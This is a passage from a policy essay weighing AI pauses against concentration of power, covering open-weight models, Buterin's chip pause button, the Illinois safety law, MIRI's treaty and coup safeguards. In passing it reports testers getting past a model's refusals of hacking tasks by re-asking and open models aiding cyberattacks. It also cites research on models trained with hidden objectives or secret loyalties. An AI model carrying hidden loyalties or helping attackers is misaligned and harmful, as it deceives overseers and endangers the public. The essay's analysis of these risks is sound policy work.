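| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 1.4 to 1.5 times | 2.8 to 3.4 times |

If capability doubled every month, a six-month lag would make the leader 64 times as capable as the open models. Open models therefore spread power well at today's pace of progress but would spread it poorly during an intelligence explosion. The lag also matters more for some uses than others. A six-month-old model can help a citizen with a tax dispute almost as well as the newest one, but it could be much worse at detecting a secret loyalty in the newest closed model or keeping that model out of a computer network.

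### Who runs open models, and who pays for them?

Open models are cheap to run. AISI used developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one long attempt at its simulated network attack, in which a model processes 100 million tokens. An attempt cost about $85 with each of the two Anthropic models used for comparison. Two Chinese open models cost less, at $46 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made less progress. With $1 million, a university could pay for about 12,000 attempts with either Anthropic model, 22,000 with GLM-5.2 or 840,000 with V4-Pro.

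People who own a good graphics card can run open models without paying anyone per token. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards matched the frontier within a year or less. The open models that AISI tested are larger and need much more hardware. Open release benefits both a person with a laptop and a company with a server room, but the company can run a better model.

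Training costs far more, and somebody has to pay for it. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* explains why some companies do so and then give their models away. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "Free AI should be great for chips". Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little by giving models away and hurts rivals that charge for theirs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 6,500-word essay in August that concentrating AI in a few companies was itself a danger. Meta had kept its new flagship model closed in April, but it released a smaller open one alongside the essay.

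Z.ai relies on investors. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. Yet Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January at $7 billion, was worth $65 billion on the stock market in July. Investors who pay that much presumably expect large profits one day, and selling access to a closed model is the usual way to make such profits.

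Many of the best open models are Chinese, so their supply also depends on the Chinese government. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability, and concludes that China hasn't decided how to balance these with openness. If China closed its models, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but those would gradually fall behind. It would be odd for people who fear authoritarian governments to rely on one to keep AI open. Konwinski's commons could avoid this if public money proved more dependable than the generosity of chip makers and advertisers.

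### Nobody can recall a released model

The developer of a closed model can add filters, ban users who misuse it, or switch it off. AISI notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish weights, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The safeguards are often weak to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, helped develop attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was the best open model at hacking that the institutes had tested, though far behind the leading American models.

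Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic loses customers to Z.ai, and in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute sees such warnings as a conflict of interest, though he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere. Epoch AI later produced independent evidence of the risk. Software developers often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the weakness is. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

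None of this directly prevents a pause. A ban on training more capable models doesn't require anyone to give up an old one. Enforcement is the difficulty, because a person who starts from a released model can skip the early stages of training. Suppose that training a model at the legal limit from scratch takes 100,000 chips, and that improving a released model until it passes the limit takes 1% as many. Inspectors would then have to look for groups of 1,000 chips from the first day. If the chips needed for a run from scratch fell threefold a year, they would reach 1,000 only after:

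years = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2

So openly releasing a model just below the limit could make a pause as hard to enforce at the start as it would otherwise have been after four years. The 1% is only an illustration, and large improvements may take many more chips than that, since the leading companies now spend heavily on the later stages of training. Still, the calculation suggests that people who might want a long pause have reason to care about releases years before it starts, because each one uses up part of the safety margin PauseAI hopes to gain by stopping early.

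AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before open models can find them. If a pause bound only the leading closed developers and open developers kept going, that time would run out within about four to seven months. People who fear the leading companies would be glad to see them lose their advantage, but hospitals and electricity companies might not have fixed their weaknesses by then. A pause that also covered open developers would have to bind Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so China would have to agree to it.

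Because nobody can recall an openly released model, open release also protects people from the powerful. A president who controlled the AI companies could quickly cut off his opponents' access to closed models, but he couldn't do much about copies already on their computers. Someone whose main fear is a coup could therefore want companies to publish today's models and also stop training better ones. The published models would make the pause somewhat harder to enforce, but they would give the public some defence during it. People who worry mainly about hackers and biological weapons would see this position as riskier.

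### Buterin's pause button

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, supports open technology and has also designed a pause. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defends "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, as long as they don't put anyone in charge. His examples include air filters, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from open-source instructions, and more secure software.

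Buterin disagrees with people who want to spread every technology as fast as possible. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. Open release could then cause the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent. On misuse, Howard argues that most people are good and would use AI to protect one another. That would be enough if a thousand defenders could stop one attacker, but they might not be able to stop a contagious enough virus.

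He is also wary of slowing technology down, because growth has done people so much good and because anyone who cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. But AI safety researchers told him that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for the world to build the defences he wanted. He replied with two proposals. He would start with liability for people who use AI to cause harm and, to some extent, for the companies that develop and supply it. He would also consider holding owners liable when an AI hacks their equipment, to give everyone a reason to improve their security.

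If liability turned out to be too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Each new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received a digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which had no military ties. The signatures wouldn't name particular devices, so the bodies would have to authorise all the chips or none. Consumer hardware would be exempt, and he thinks the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to laptops.

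Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each signature would work for every chip, so governments would find it hard to exempt their own militaries. He would rather limit everyone equally, and he contrasts this with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits.

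Because the chips need all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could stop them by refusing to sign. That makes a pause easy to start and hard to end. A body that abused this power couldn't keep its own chips running, so it would gain little, but it could threaten every business that depends on AI. The pause would also be much harsher than a ban on training. Companies run their existing models on the same industrial chips, so most people would lose services like ChatGPT.

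The scheme would take years to become effective, because chips made before it started wouldn't need signatures. Governments would therefore have to install the button long before they knew whether they needed it. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling every nine months, like the largest clusters, and nobody retires any, the old chips would still make up 10% of the total after two and a half years and 1% after five. Governments couldn't achieve Buterin's 90% cut before the first date or his 99% cut before the second.

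The length of the pause roughly matches the size of the cut in computing power. If better algorithms kept reducing the need for computing power threefold a year, they would cancel most of a tenfold cut within two years. A hundredfold cut would last about twice as long. Buterin calls both of his strategies stopgaps, and expects laptops to be able to do in five years anything a supercomputer can do now.

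Open models help make this pause acceptable to people who fear concentrated power. During the cut, the owners of the largest data centres would lose nearly all their computing power, while people with ordinary computers would keep theirs, along with any models they had downloaded. At the pace Epoch AI measured in 2025, those models would be no more than a year behind the frontier. For a year or two, the leading companies would lose almost all of their biggest advantage, the number of AI workers they can run. The pause would do nothing about a dangerous model that could run on a laptop, but Buterin expects the most powerful models to be closed anyway.

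According to Coinlive, one online critic called the plan naive because nobody would enforce it by military force. Buterin agreed that it would be very difficult, but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI. Manufacturers would have to put the component in every industrial chip, and the United States and China would have to let foreign officials switch off their data centres. Neither government has offered anything close to that in their talks so far.

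## Can a slowdown be designed so that it spreads power?

Buterin's pause button would take computing power away from the companies and governments that have the most of it, but it would also let any one of three international bodies stop AI services everywhere. Most features of a slowdown likewise make it harder for one group to gain too much power and easier for another, so designers usually have to combine several. Governments and companies have already tried milder forms of a few of these features.

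### Rules for the largest developers only

A rule that covers only the largest developers spares small companies the cost of complying. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is a recent example. Its strictest duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had similar laws with the same revenue threshold.

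From 2028 these developers must publish a plan for judging and reducing the risk that their models will cause a catastrophe. They must also pay an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it, which neither California nor New York requires.

The revenue condition matters because a fixed computing-power threshold covers more companies as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the Illinois threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But revenue is an imperfect measure of importance. Z.ai, which makes some of the best open-weight models, earned too little in 2025 to have faced the strictest duties in 2026, even if they had been in force. This may please people who want trailing companies to catch up, but probably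 not those who worry about the hacking skills of Z.ai's models.

The Illinois law doesn't slow developers down, because it sets no limit on training and lets each one choose its own risk thresholds. A company that breaks its published plan would pay at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. The law shows that a legislature can single out a few companies, but not that those companies would obey an order to stop training.

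The law also leaves out governments, since it defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation and excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A national pause with the same definitions would exempt the armed forces.

### Published criteria and appeals

Quintin Pope wanted officials to judge only narrow, measurable safety questions. Export controls give a government much broader power, because it can restrict a technology on national security grounds, not just for failing a published test. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Claude Fable 5, which forced Anthropic to disable both. The company was offering a newer version of Fable by November, but a government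 could use the same power to punish a developer.

Published criteria would make that harder. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but that they share no common benchmark. A company that sets its own threshold can choose one it expects to stay below. A common standard would prevent this, as long as the leading companies didn't write it.

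A right of appeal would give a developer some protection against an unfair refusal. In Illinois, the attorney general has to go to court to collect the main penalties, so a judge can check the decision. An appeal against a training ban would raise the harder question of whether the ban stays in force until the judge rules. If it does, a trailing developer that officials wrongly stopped would fall further behind each month. If the court suspends the ban, a leading developer might finish training the model before the ruling.

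A deadline could reduce the problem. Under American law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gives the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release, according to Channels TV's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development* (2026). Persuasion describes these reviews as voluntary. Short deadlines protect developers from officials who never decide, but they also help companies whose models are too complicated to assess in a month.

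### How the pause ends

Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September 2026, with a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce it. If it worked, the ban would stop a company from using superintelligence to take power. But the president can dismiss the head of a Cabinet department, so one person would have a great deal of influence over the enforcers for as long as the ban lasted.

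If a pause has a fixed end date, its supporters have to persuade the authorities to renew it, instead of its opponents having to persuade them to lift it. An end date doesn't guarantee that the pause will end, though. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

If a pause has an end date, companies also know when to have their chips ready, which could make an overhang worse. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would avoid this. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, for about ten years factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but aren't practical for training new ones. The researchers write in Mint that governments would phase out the old training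 chips once production of the new ones had increased. Companies would then have few training chips when the pause ended.

Inference-only chips could concentrate power in another way. Some would have the structure and weights of one approved model built into the hardware, so a customer who wanted to switch to a rival's model might have to buy new chips. Whoever approved the models would influence which companies' products the world used for years. Approving enough open-weight models could reduce the problem. A few companies already make chips for particular models, but these chips have had limited appeal because customers move on to better models quickly. A pause on training would remove that disadvantage.

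### Access for legislatures, courts and researchers

Sharing the best models with outsiders would reduce the power that a company gets from keeping them secret. Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. They suggest including legislators from several parties, auditors, academics, journalists and officials from friendly governments. They would not widely share AI that designs weapons, but would have several government bodies oversee it.

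A legislature with an ordinary subscription to a company's best model would get useful advice but would have little chance of discovering a secret loyalty in the model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. The teams that could examine the training data succeeded, but the team that could only ask the model questions didn't.

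Companies have begun to give evaluators access. Zee News' *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI* (2026) reports that the employee-level access Anthropic promised in September will be permanent. The Korea Times argues that one company can't establish such a system alone and that governments and other developers need to agree to it. Companies can withdraw access that they give voluntarily.

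The Illinois law provides much less. Auditors must get the materials they reasonably need, but the company can stop them from copying documents or taking notes. Developers will send a state emergency agency regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The General Assembly will get a yearly report with anonymised, combined data about safety incidents, starting by January 2029. The legislature thus gave itself less information than it gave the executive branch, which it is supposed to keep in check.

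Sharing also creates more opportunities for theft and misuse. Like releasing open-weight models, sharing helps less if a few people still control most of the computing power. A slowdown wouldn't change that, but a law could reserve computing power for legislatures and courts.

### Several parties in control

A pause could also require several independent bodies to agree on each decision. Suppose three bodies vote on whether to stop training runs. Each has a 10% chance of voting to stop a harmless run, perhaps for political reasons, and a 10% chance of failing to vote to stop a dangerous one. If they decide independently, the chance of a mistake depends on how many votes it takes to stop a run.

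| Votes needed to stop a run | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Chance of letting a dangerous run continue |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

The 27% is 1 − 0.9³, the chance that at least one of the three makes a mistake, and the 0.1% is 0.1³, the chance that all of them do. Under Buterin's scheme, one body can stop everything by refusing to sign, as in the first row. Requiring two votes looks like a good compromise only if the bodies are independent. If two of them always follow the same government, that government decides every case, and the chance of each kind of mistake goes back up to 10%.

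Shared control has a poor precedent in nuclear weapons. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee to manage development of the atomic bomb. The Americans and British promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946, once the United States needed its partners less, Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation.

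Shared control therefore lasts longer when every party has something the others need. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times. Europe's 5% alone might not stop the other two from withdrawing a European veto over AI training, but Europe also has leverage through chipmaking. Makers of the most advanced chips need ASML's machines, and Mint reports that ASML in turn depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors.

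### Measures against coups that don't need a slowdown

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules for how people may use AI, technical checks to enforce the rules, and ways to involve more people in decisions about AI. Their most important military rule is that no one person should command enough AI systems to stage a coup. An army could put small groups of systems under different officers, or it could require several people to approve orders to a large group and let a court veto illegal ones. They also suggest, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers. Each weapon could have a remote off switch that people control and that works without the AI's cooperation.

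Within AI companies, they would divide the training of a model between teams, so that nobody could insert a secret loyalty alone, and would have several people review the code. After training, the company would compute a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. It would also log what employees ask its AI systems to do, and the systems would alert outsiders if somebody asked for help with a coup.

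| Measure | What it would prevent | Effect on the pace of AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting command of military AI | A president whose robots obey only him | None, though armies may adopt robots more slowly |
| Buying military AI from several developers | One developer secretly controlling the army | None, but several developers must remain competitive |
| Training AI to refuse to help with coups | Leaders using AI to plan a takeover | Small, unless the AI also refuses legitimate work |
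| Auditing models for secret loyalties | Executives or officials secretly controlling AI | Some delay before release or internal use |
| Dividing up development and reviewing code | The same | Slower research |
| Requiring approval for dangerous projects | Secret development of weapons | Delays to those projects |

The best protections against a coup by a president, in the first two rows, would hardly affect AI research. A legislature could pass a law on military command without asking any company to stop training. People who mainly fear coups therefore have good reason to put such laws ahead of a pause.

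Protecting against a company's executives takes more time. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that many of the security measures could reduce productivity, and a company in a close race might skip them for that reason. A slowdown that applied to every leading company would make the measures easier to adopt and help auditors keep up with the models they inspect.

Someone trying to seize power could remove many of these measures. Davidson and colleagues think contracts would be hard to undermine, because a government can't change a company's terms of service by itself. But Mythos and Fable show that a government can pressure a company in other ways, so a law that only the legislature can repeal would be safer. Davidson and colleagues also argue that many leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even measures that can be removed could prevent some coups.

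### A treaty to stop superintelligence

MIRI's team for technical governance has written a far stricter design. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the full text of a treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the treaty would set low limits on training in general:

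- No one could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further.
- Any run above 10²² operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

The treaty's main limit on computing power is a hundredth of the Illinois threshold. DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, used about four times as much as the limit allows. The treaty would therefore stop the followers as well as the leaders, preserving the leaders' advantage in the short term.

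To check compliance, governments would track new chips from the factory and move existing ones into monitored buildings. The rule would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that number to exclude nearly all private individuals while making illegal training very slow. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so with all 16 chips running at full speed, reaching the main limit would take:

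10²⁴ / (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

At half speed, which is more realistic, it would take four. But better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would any other, and at the current pace of improvement a single chip could do the work of 16 within about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that inspectors could check ordinary computers and think doing so would be morally undesirable, so the treaty would ban the research that makes training cheaper.

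Barnett feared that suppressing such research would require a police state. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that any approved training run used only permitted methods. That would be far less intrusive than watching everyone, but it would still criminalise some ideas. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites a precedent, the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it.

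Experts disagree about how easily a country could cheat. Anthropic said in June that training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to Channels TV. The hardwired pause's designers say in Mint that going well beyond today's best models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Both could be right, because they may have different amounts of training in mind. A run that reached the treaty's main limit in six months would need only about 130 H100s at half speed, which would cost around $4 million. Somebody could hide those in an office building, but the resulting model would have used less than a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The low limit gives inspectors time to find cheaters before they get close to superintelligence.

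An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and adjusts the limits, and either country could veto the body's decisions. The head could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Since the council also approves surprise inspections by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Both would therefore keep using their intelligence agencies to check on each other.

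Under the treaty, if a country tried to build superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force. Anyone who trained a model above the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. An ambitious university project could therefore fall into the same legal category as a deliberate attempt to build it, although any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate.

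The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have succeeded for years, experts agree that the methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. Leaders could also require a solution to power concentration first. The members would review the treaty every three years, but either the United States or China could block fundamental changes. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and in that time the others could make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

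Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They reply that without their proposed treaty, a company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving "perhaps 1-10 individuals" in control of it. They think shared control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse by the enforcers. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but much weaker for someone who expects ordinary progress, because the treaty would then create a powerful enforcer to prevent something that might not happen for a long time. The treaty also relies on two governments, one of them a one-party state, to restrain each other, while most other countries would have no vote.

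### Strong rules need strong enforcers

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't restrain other countries, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A longer pause therefore needs an enforcer that can act in more countries. A two-year pause would probably need inspectors in Chinese data centres, and a ten-year pause would need some way to stop every other country.

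Clever design can reduce the power an enforcer needs. The hardwired pause would focus enforcement on a few factories and suppliers, so governments could leave most people alone. But the governments that controlled those factories would decide who could have training chips, which might be the most valuable product in the world when the pause ended.

Weak rules are safer for people who fear the state, and they are easier to pass. But Illinois officials can't use a $3 million fine to take over the AI industry or to stop Anthropic. An institution able to stop OpenAI, Anthropic and the US armed forces would have to be more powerful than all of them in at least that respect. If nobody has that power, the leaders can keep racing, and the new powers they gain may be as hard to take away as the institution's would be.

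## Which beliefs turn the same fear into opposite conclusions?

Anyone who fears concentrated power has to compare the danger that somebody gains too much power while AI develops quickly with the danger that the people who slow AI down gain it instead. Simple arithmetic shows how people can take both dangers seriously and still disagree about a slowdown.

Let r be the chance that power becomes extremely concentrated if development stays fast. A slowdown would remove part of that danger, so let c be the share that remains. Let i be the added chance that the slowdown itself entrenches a few companies to that extreme degree, and g the added chance that it gives governments that much power. Without a slowdown the total chance is r, and with one it is c × r + i + g. Someone who cares only about concentration therefore prefers the slowdown when:

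i + g < (1 − c) × r

The left side is the danger a slowdown adds, and the right side is the danger it removes. Adding the chances assumes that at most one of the routes can happen. If the routes were independent, the total would be slightly lower, because two of them could happen together.

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Example | r | c | i | g | Danger added | Danger removed | Slowdown better? |
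|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Fast AI is less dangerous | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | No |
| Governments are more dangerous | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | No |
| The slowdown backfires | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.06 | No |

In the last row, c is above 1, so the slowdown makes the original danger worse, perhaps by letting a less cautious country take the lead. Since i and g can't be negative, such a slowdown can't lower the total danger. Even a slowdown that removes the original danger completely can't lower the total if i + g is at least r.

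People can reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing much. Suppose two people both put r at 0.30. The first accepts the other numbers in the first row, while the second thinks c is 0.6, i is 0.07 and g is 0.08. With any one of those changes alone, the slowdown would still remove more than it adds, but with all three it adds 0.15 and removes only 0.12.

### How long leads last

The value of r depends heavily on whether a lead in AI would last long enough for someone to turn it into political power. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is one of the few published numbers close to r, but it covers only coups in one country and doesn't assume any particular pace of development.

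In the AXRP interview, Davidson explained his estimate. He thought it likely that very few companies would develop superintelligence and that their chief executives would want somewhat more influence. As an example, he cited Elon Musk changing his chatbot's instructions to promote political views he liked. He was less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as creating a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested a chance of about 40% for each of two such steps, or 16% for both. He then wondered whether to add the chance of a coup by a head of state to the chance of one by a company.

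Davidson didn't add the two routes together, but if each had a 16% chance and they were mutually exclusive, the total would be 32%. With the other numbers from the first row, a slowdown is better only if r is above about 17%, so his rough reasoning allows values of r above and below that threshold.

Other measures can also change r. If good laws on military command cut r from 0.30 to 0.10, the example would move from the first row to the second, and a slowdown would no longer be worthwhile. This helps explain why people who study coups can fear them and still put narrower remedies first.

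### Whom people distrust

Distrust of governments seems to count against a slowdown because it raises the estimated risk that enforcing one would concentrate power. But it should often raise the estimated risk from fast development as well. A president could use robots to ignore the courts without a pause, so fast development carries that risk too. For someone who thinks governments are the main threat, this distrust is a reason to oppose a slowdown only if enforcing it would make governments much more dangerous than they would be anyway.

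People also disagree about what counts as extreme concentration. One reader of Davidson's post introducing the coup report he wrote with colleagues worried about everyone outside the country that controlled the most powerful AI, even if that country had no coup. The reader thought the United Nations might be the only acceptable controller. For that person, r could be high even if American democracy survived.

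Davidson is more optimistic about a United States that remains democratic. In the AXRP interview, he said that many of the groups that share power there believe in trade and democracy and wouldn't want to dominate countries like Britain. American companies would also compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down, while he thought a dictator could force them all to charge extortionate prices. He was much less hopeful about autocracies such as China and Russia, where he thought leaders had already completed half or more of the steps to an AI-enabled takeover. A slowdown might give democracies time to write better laws, but it wouldn't necessarily help people whose rulers don't want to limit their own power.

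### Whether the rule covers everyone

If a rule stops only some developers, c depends on what the others do. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He reasons that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, an American slowdown could reduce the danger even before China agreed to anything. If Chinese companies could progress just as fast without American models to learn from, c might be close to 1 or above it.

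The capabilities of today's models matter too. If GPT-4 was already good enough to police opinions, as Pope thought, slowing work on better models wouldn't stop a government from using it that way. Someone who mainly fears mass surveillance should therefore put c near 1, while someone who mainly fears a robot army could put it much lower, because nobody has built one yet.

### How long it lasts

Barnett argued in 2023 that the benefits of a pause would shrink with each extra year, while its drawbacks would grow. On this view, the same person could consider a short pause worthwhile and a long one harmful.

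Suppose, for illustration, that r stays at 0.30 and i at 0.05, and that each year of a pause removes a fifth of the remaining danger from fast AI, so that c = 0.8ᵗ after t years. Suppose also that the danger from governments grows with the square of the pause's length, so that g = 0.01 × t².

| Length of pause | Danger removed | Danger added | Slowdown better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.06 | 0.06 | No difference |
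| Two years | 0.11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Three years | 0.15 | 0.14 | Yes, barely |
| Four years | 0.18 | 0.21 | No |

Barnett expected a police state to become necessary only after a few decades, which implies that the danger from governments would probably grow more slowly than this. The pattern still matters, because two people who agree on every number can disagree about "a pause" if one imagines a pause lasting two years and the other ten.

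### Whether anyone can undo the harm

The inequality counts every kind of extreme concentration as equally bad, but some kinds might be easier to reverse. In the third row of the first table, g is 0.20. Someone who thinks voters would eventually take back half of the power governments gained might count that danger as 0.10. The slowdown then adds 0.15 and removes 0.18, so it reduces the total danger.

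Pope doubted that societies could recover once they passed a certain level of centralisation, whoever had caused it. Belrose called permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe, so she would not consider it less serious under a world government. Davidson told Filan that how much a coup in a less powerful country matters depends on what a person cares about. Someone focused on the very long-term future would ask whether the dictator could keep power indefinitely and win a large share of the resources in space, while someone concerned with the people living there would call the coup awful either way.

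### Where the writers stand

Nora Belrose is the clearest example of someone who puts g, the risk of tyranny from a slowdown itself, high. In the comments under her 2023 essay, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30% to 40% if a global pause actually worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at only 1% to 2%. If g is 0.30, a slowdown can lower the total risk of concentrated power only if r, the risk without a slowdown, is above 0.30. Even if r were 0.60, the slowdown would have to remove more than half of that risk. Belrose gave no figure for r. The concentration of power she worried about most under fast development was in the hands of AI systems, not people.

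Another participant in the debate asked Belrose what she meant by a pause that worked. A new world body with its own military powers would be far more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose thought a treaty might be enough but that global governance would very likely be necessary. Much of their disagreement is about whether global governance would be necessary.

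She also expected attempts at a global pause to fail. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and f is the danger that a failed attempt adds, the condition becomes:

p × (i + g) + (1 − p) × f < p × (1 − c) × r

If failure does no harm, p cancels out, so the chance of success doesn't matter. But suppose p is 0.1 and the other numbers come from the first row. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if f is below about 0.009, so a failed attempt that added one percentage point of danger would make it a bad idea. Belrose thought failure would do real harm because the least careful developers would move to countries that hadn't paused. The other participant couldn't think of many treaties that had backfired, though most don't achieve all their goals. When the chance of success is low, this disagreement could matter more than anything else in the calculation.

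Quintin Pope strongly feared centralisation, but he judged each rule by whom it would bind and how much discretion it would give officials. He also suggested measures unrelated to the pace of development, such as forbidding governments to use AI for mass censorship and preventing lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to elites and security services. He proposed a "right to refuse simulation" because he thought someone could train a model to imitate how a particular person learns, then use it to find experiences that would change that person's beliefs. He gave no probabilities for any of this.

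Matthew Barnett objected to pauses without an end date. He gave a 10% to 50% chance of such a pause happening, so that range can't serve as his value for g. More recently, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he argued that alignment looks encouraging because checking an AI's work is usually easier than doing it. People could therefore train a model slightly smarter than themselves and use it to help align the next one. He also expects society to respond strongly to AI by default. Both beliefs weaken the case for a pause on safety grounds, but neither has much bearing on concentrated power, since an aligned system could serve a dictator.

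Tom Davidson has estimated the risk of a coup at about the same level as the risk of a takeover by AI itself, and counting both risks can change whether a slowdown seems worthwhile. Suppose that each has a 10% chance, that they can't both happen, and that a slowdown would remove 60% of each risk but add 10 percentage points of new risk. It would remove 12 points in total, so overall risk would fall. If only coups counted, it would remove just 6 points, and risk would rise. In the post introducing the coup report, Davidson wrote that arguing for a slowdown because of coups "might be more convincing" if the evidence of misaligned AI was too weak to persuade people.

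He also thinks entrenchment depends on the rules. He told Filan that a very carefully designed central project could make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little currently restrains the companies or the president. He thought several regulated projects would be safer still. Yet the fictional coup in his post begins when the US government puts frontier AI under one authority, whose director makes every new system secretly loyal to himself.

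**Andy Konwinski** worries mostly about companies. Heath (2026), in *The fight to keep AI research in the open*, quotes him calling a future in which two or three firms own AI and everyone else rents it "feudalism with better branding". He is spending $100 million of his own money, through the institute he co-founded, to prevent it. In his essay, he argues that the incentives of a few organisations are pushing the field towards concentration, though nobody planned it. He accepts that their leaders may be thoughtful but replies that "good intentions are not a governance system".

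He doesn't mention a pause in his essay or say how fast AI should develop, so readers can't tell from it whether he would support one. But a licence that only the leading companies could obtain would make the future he fears more likely.

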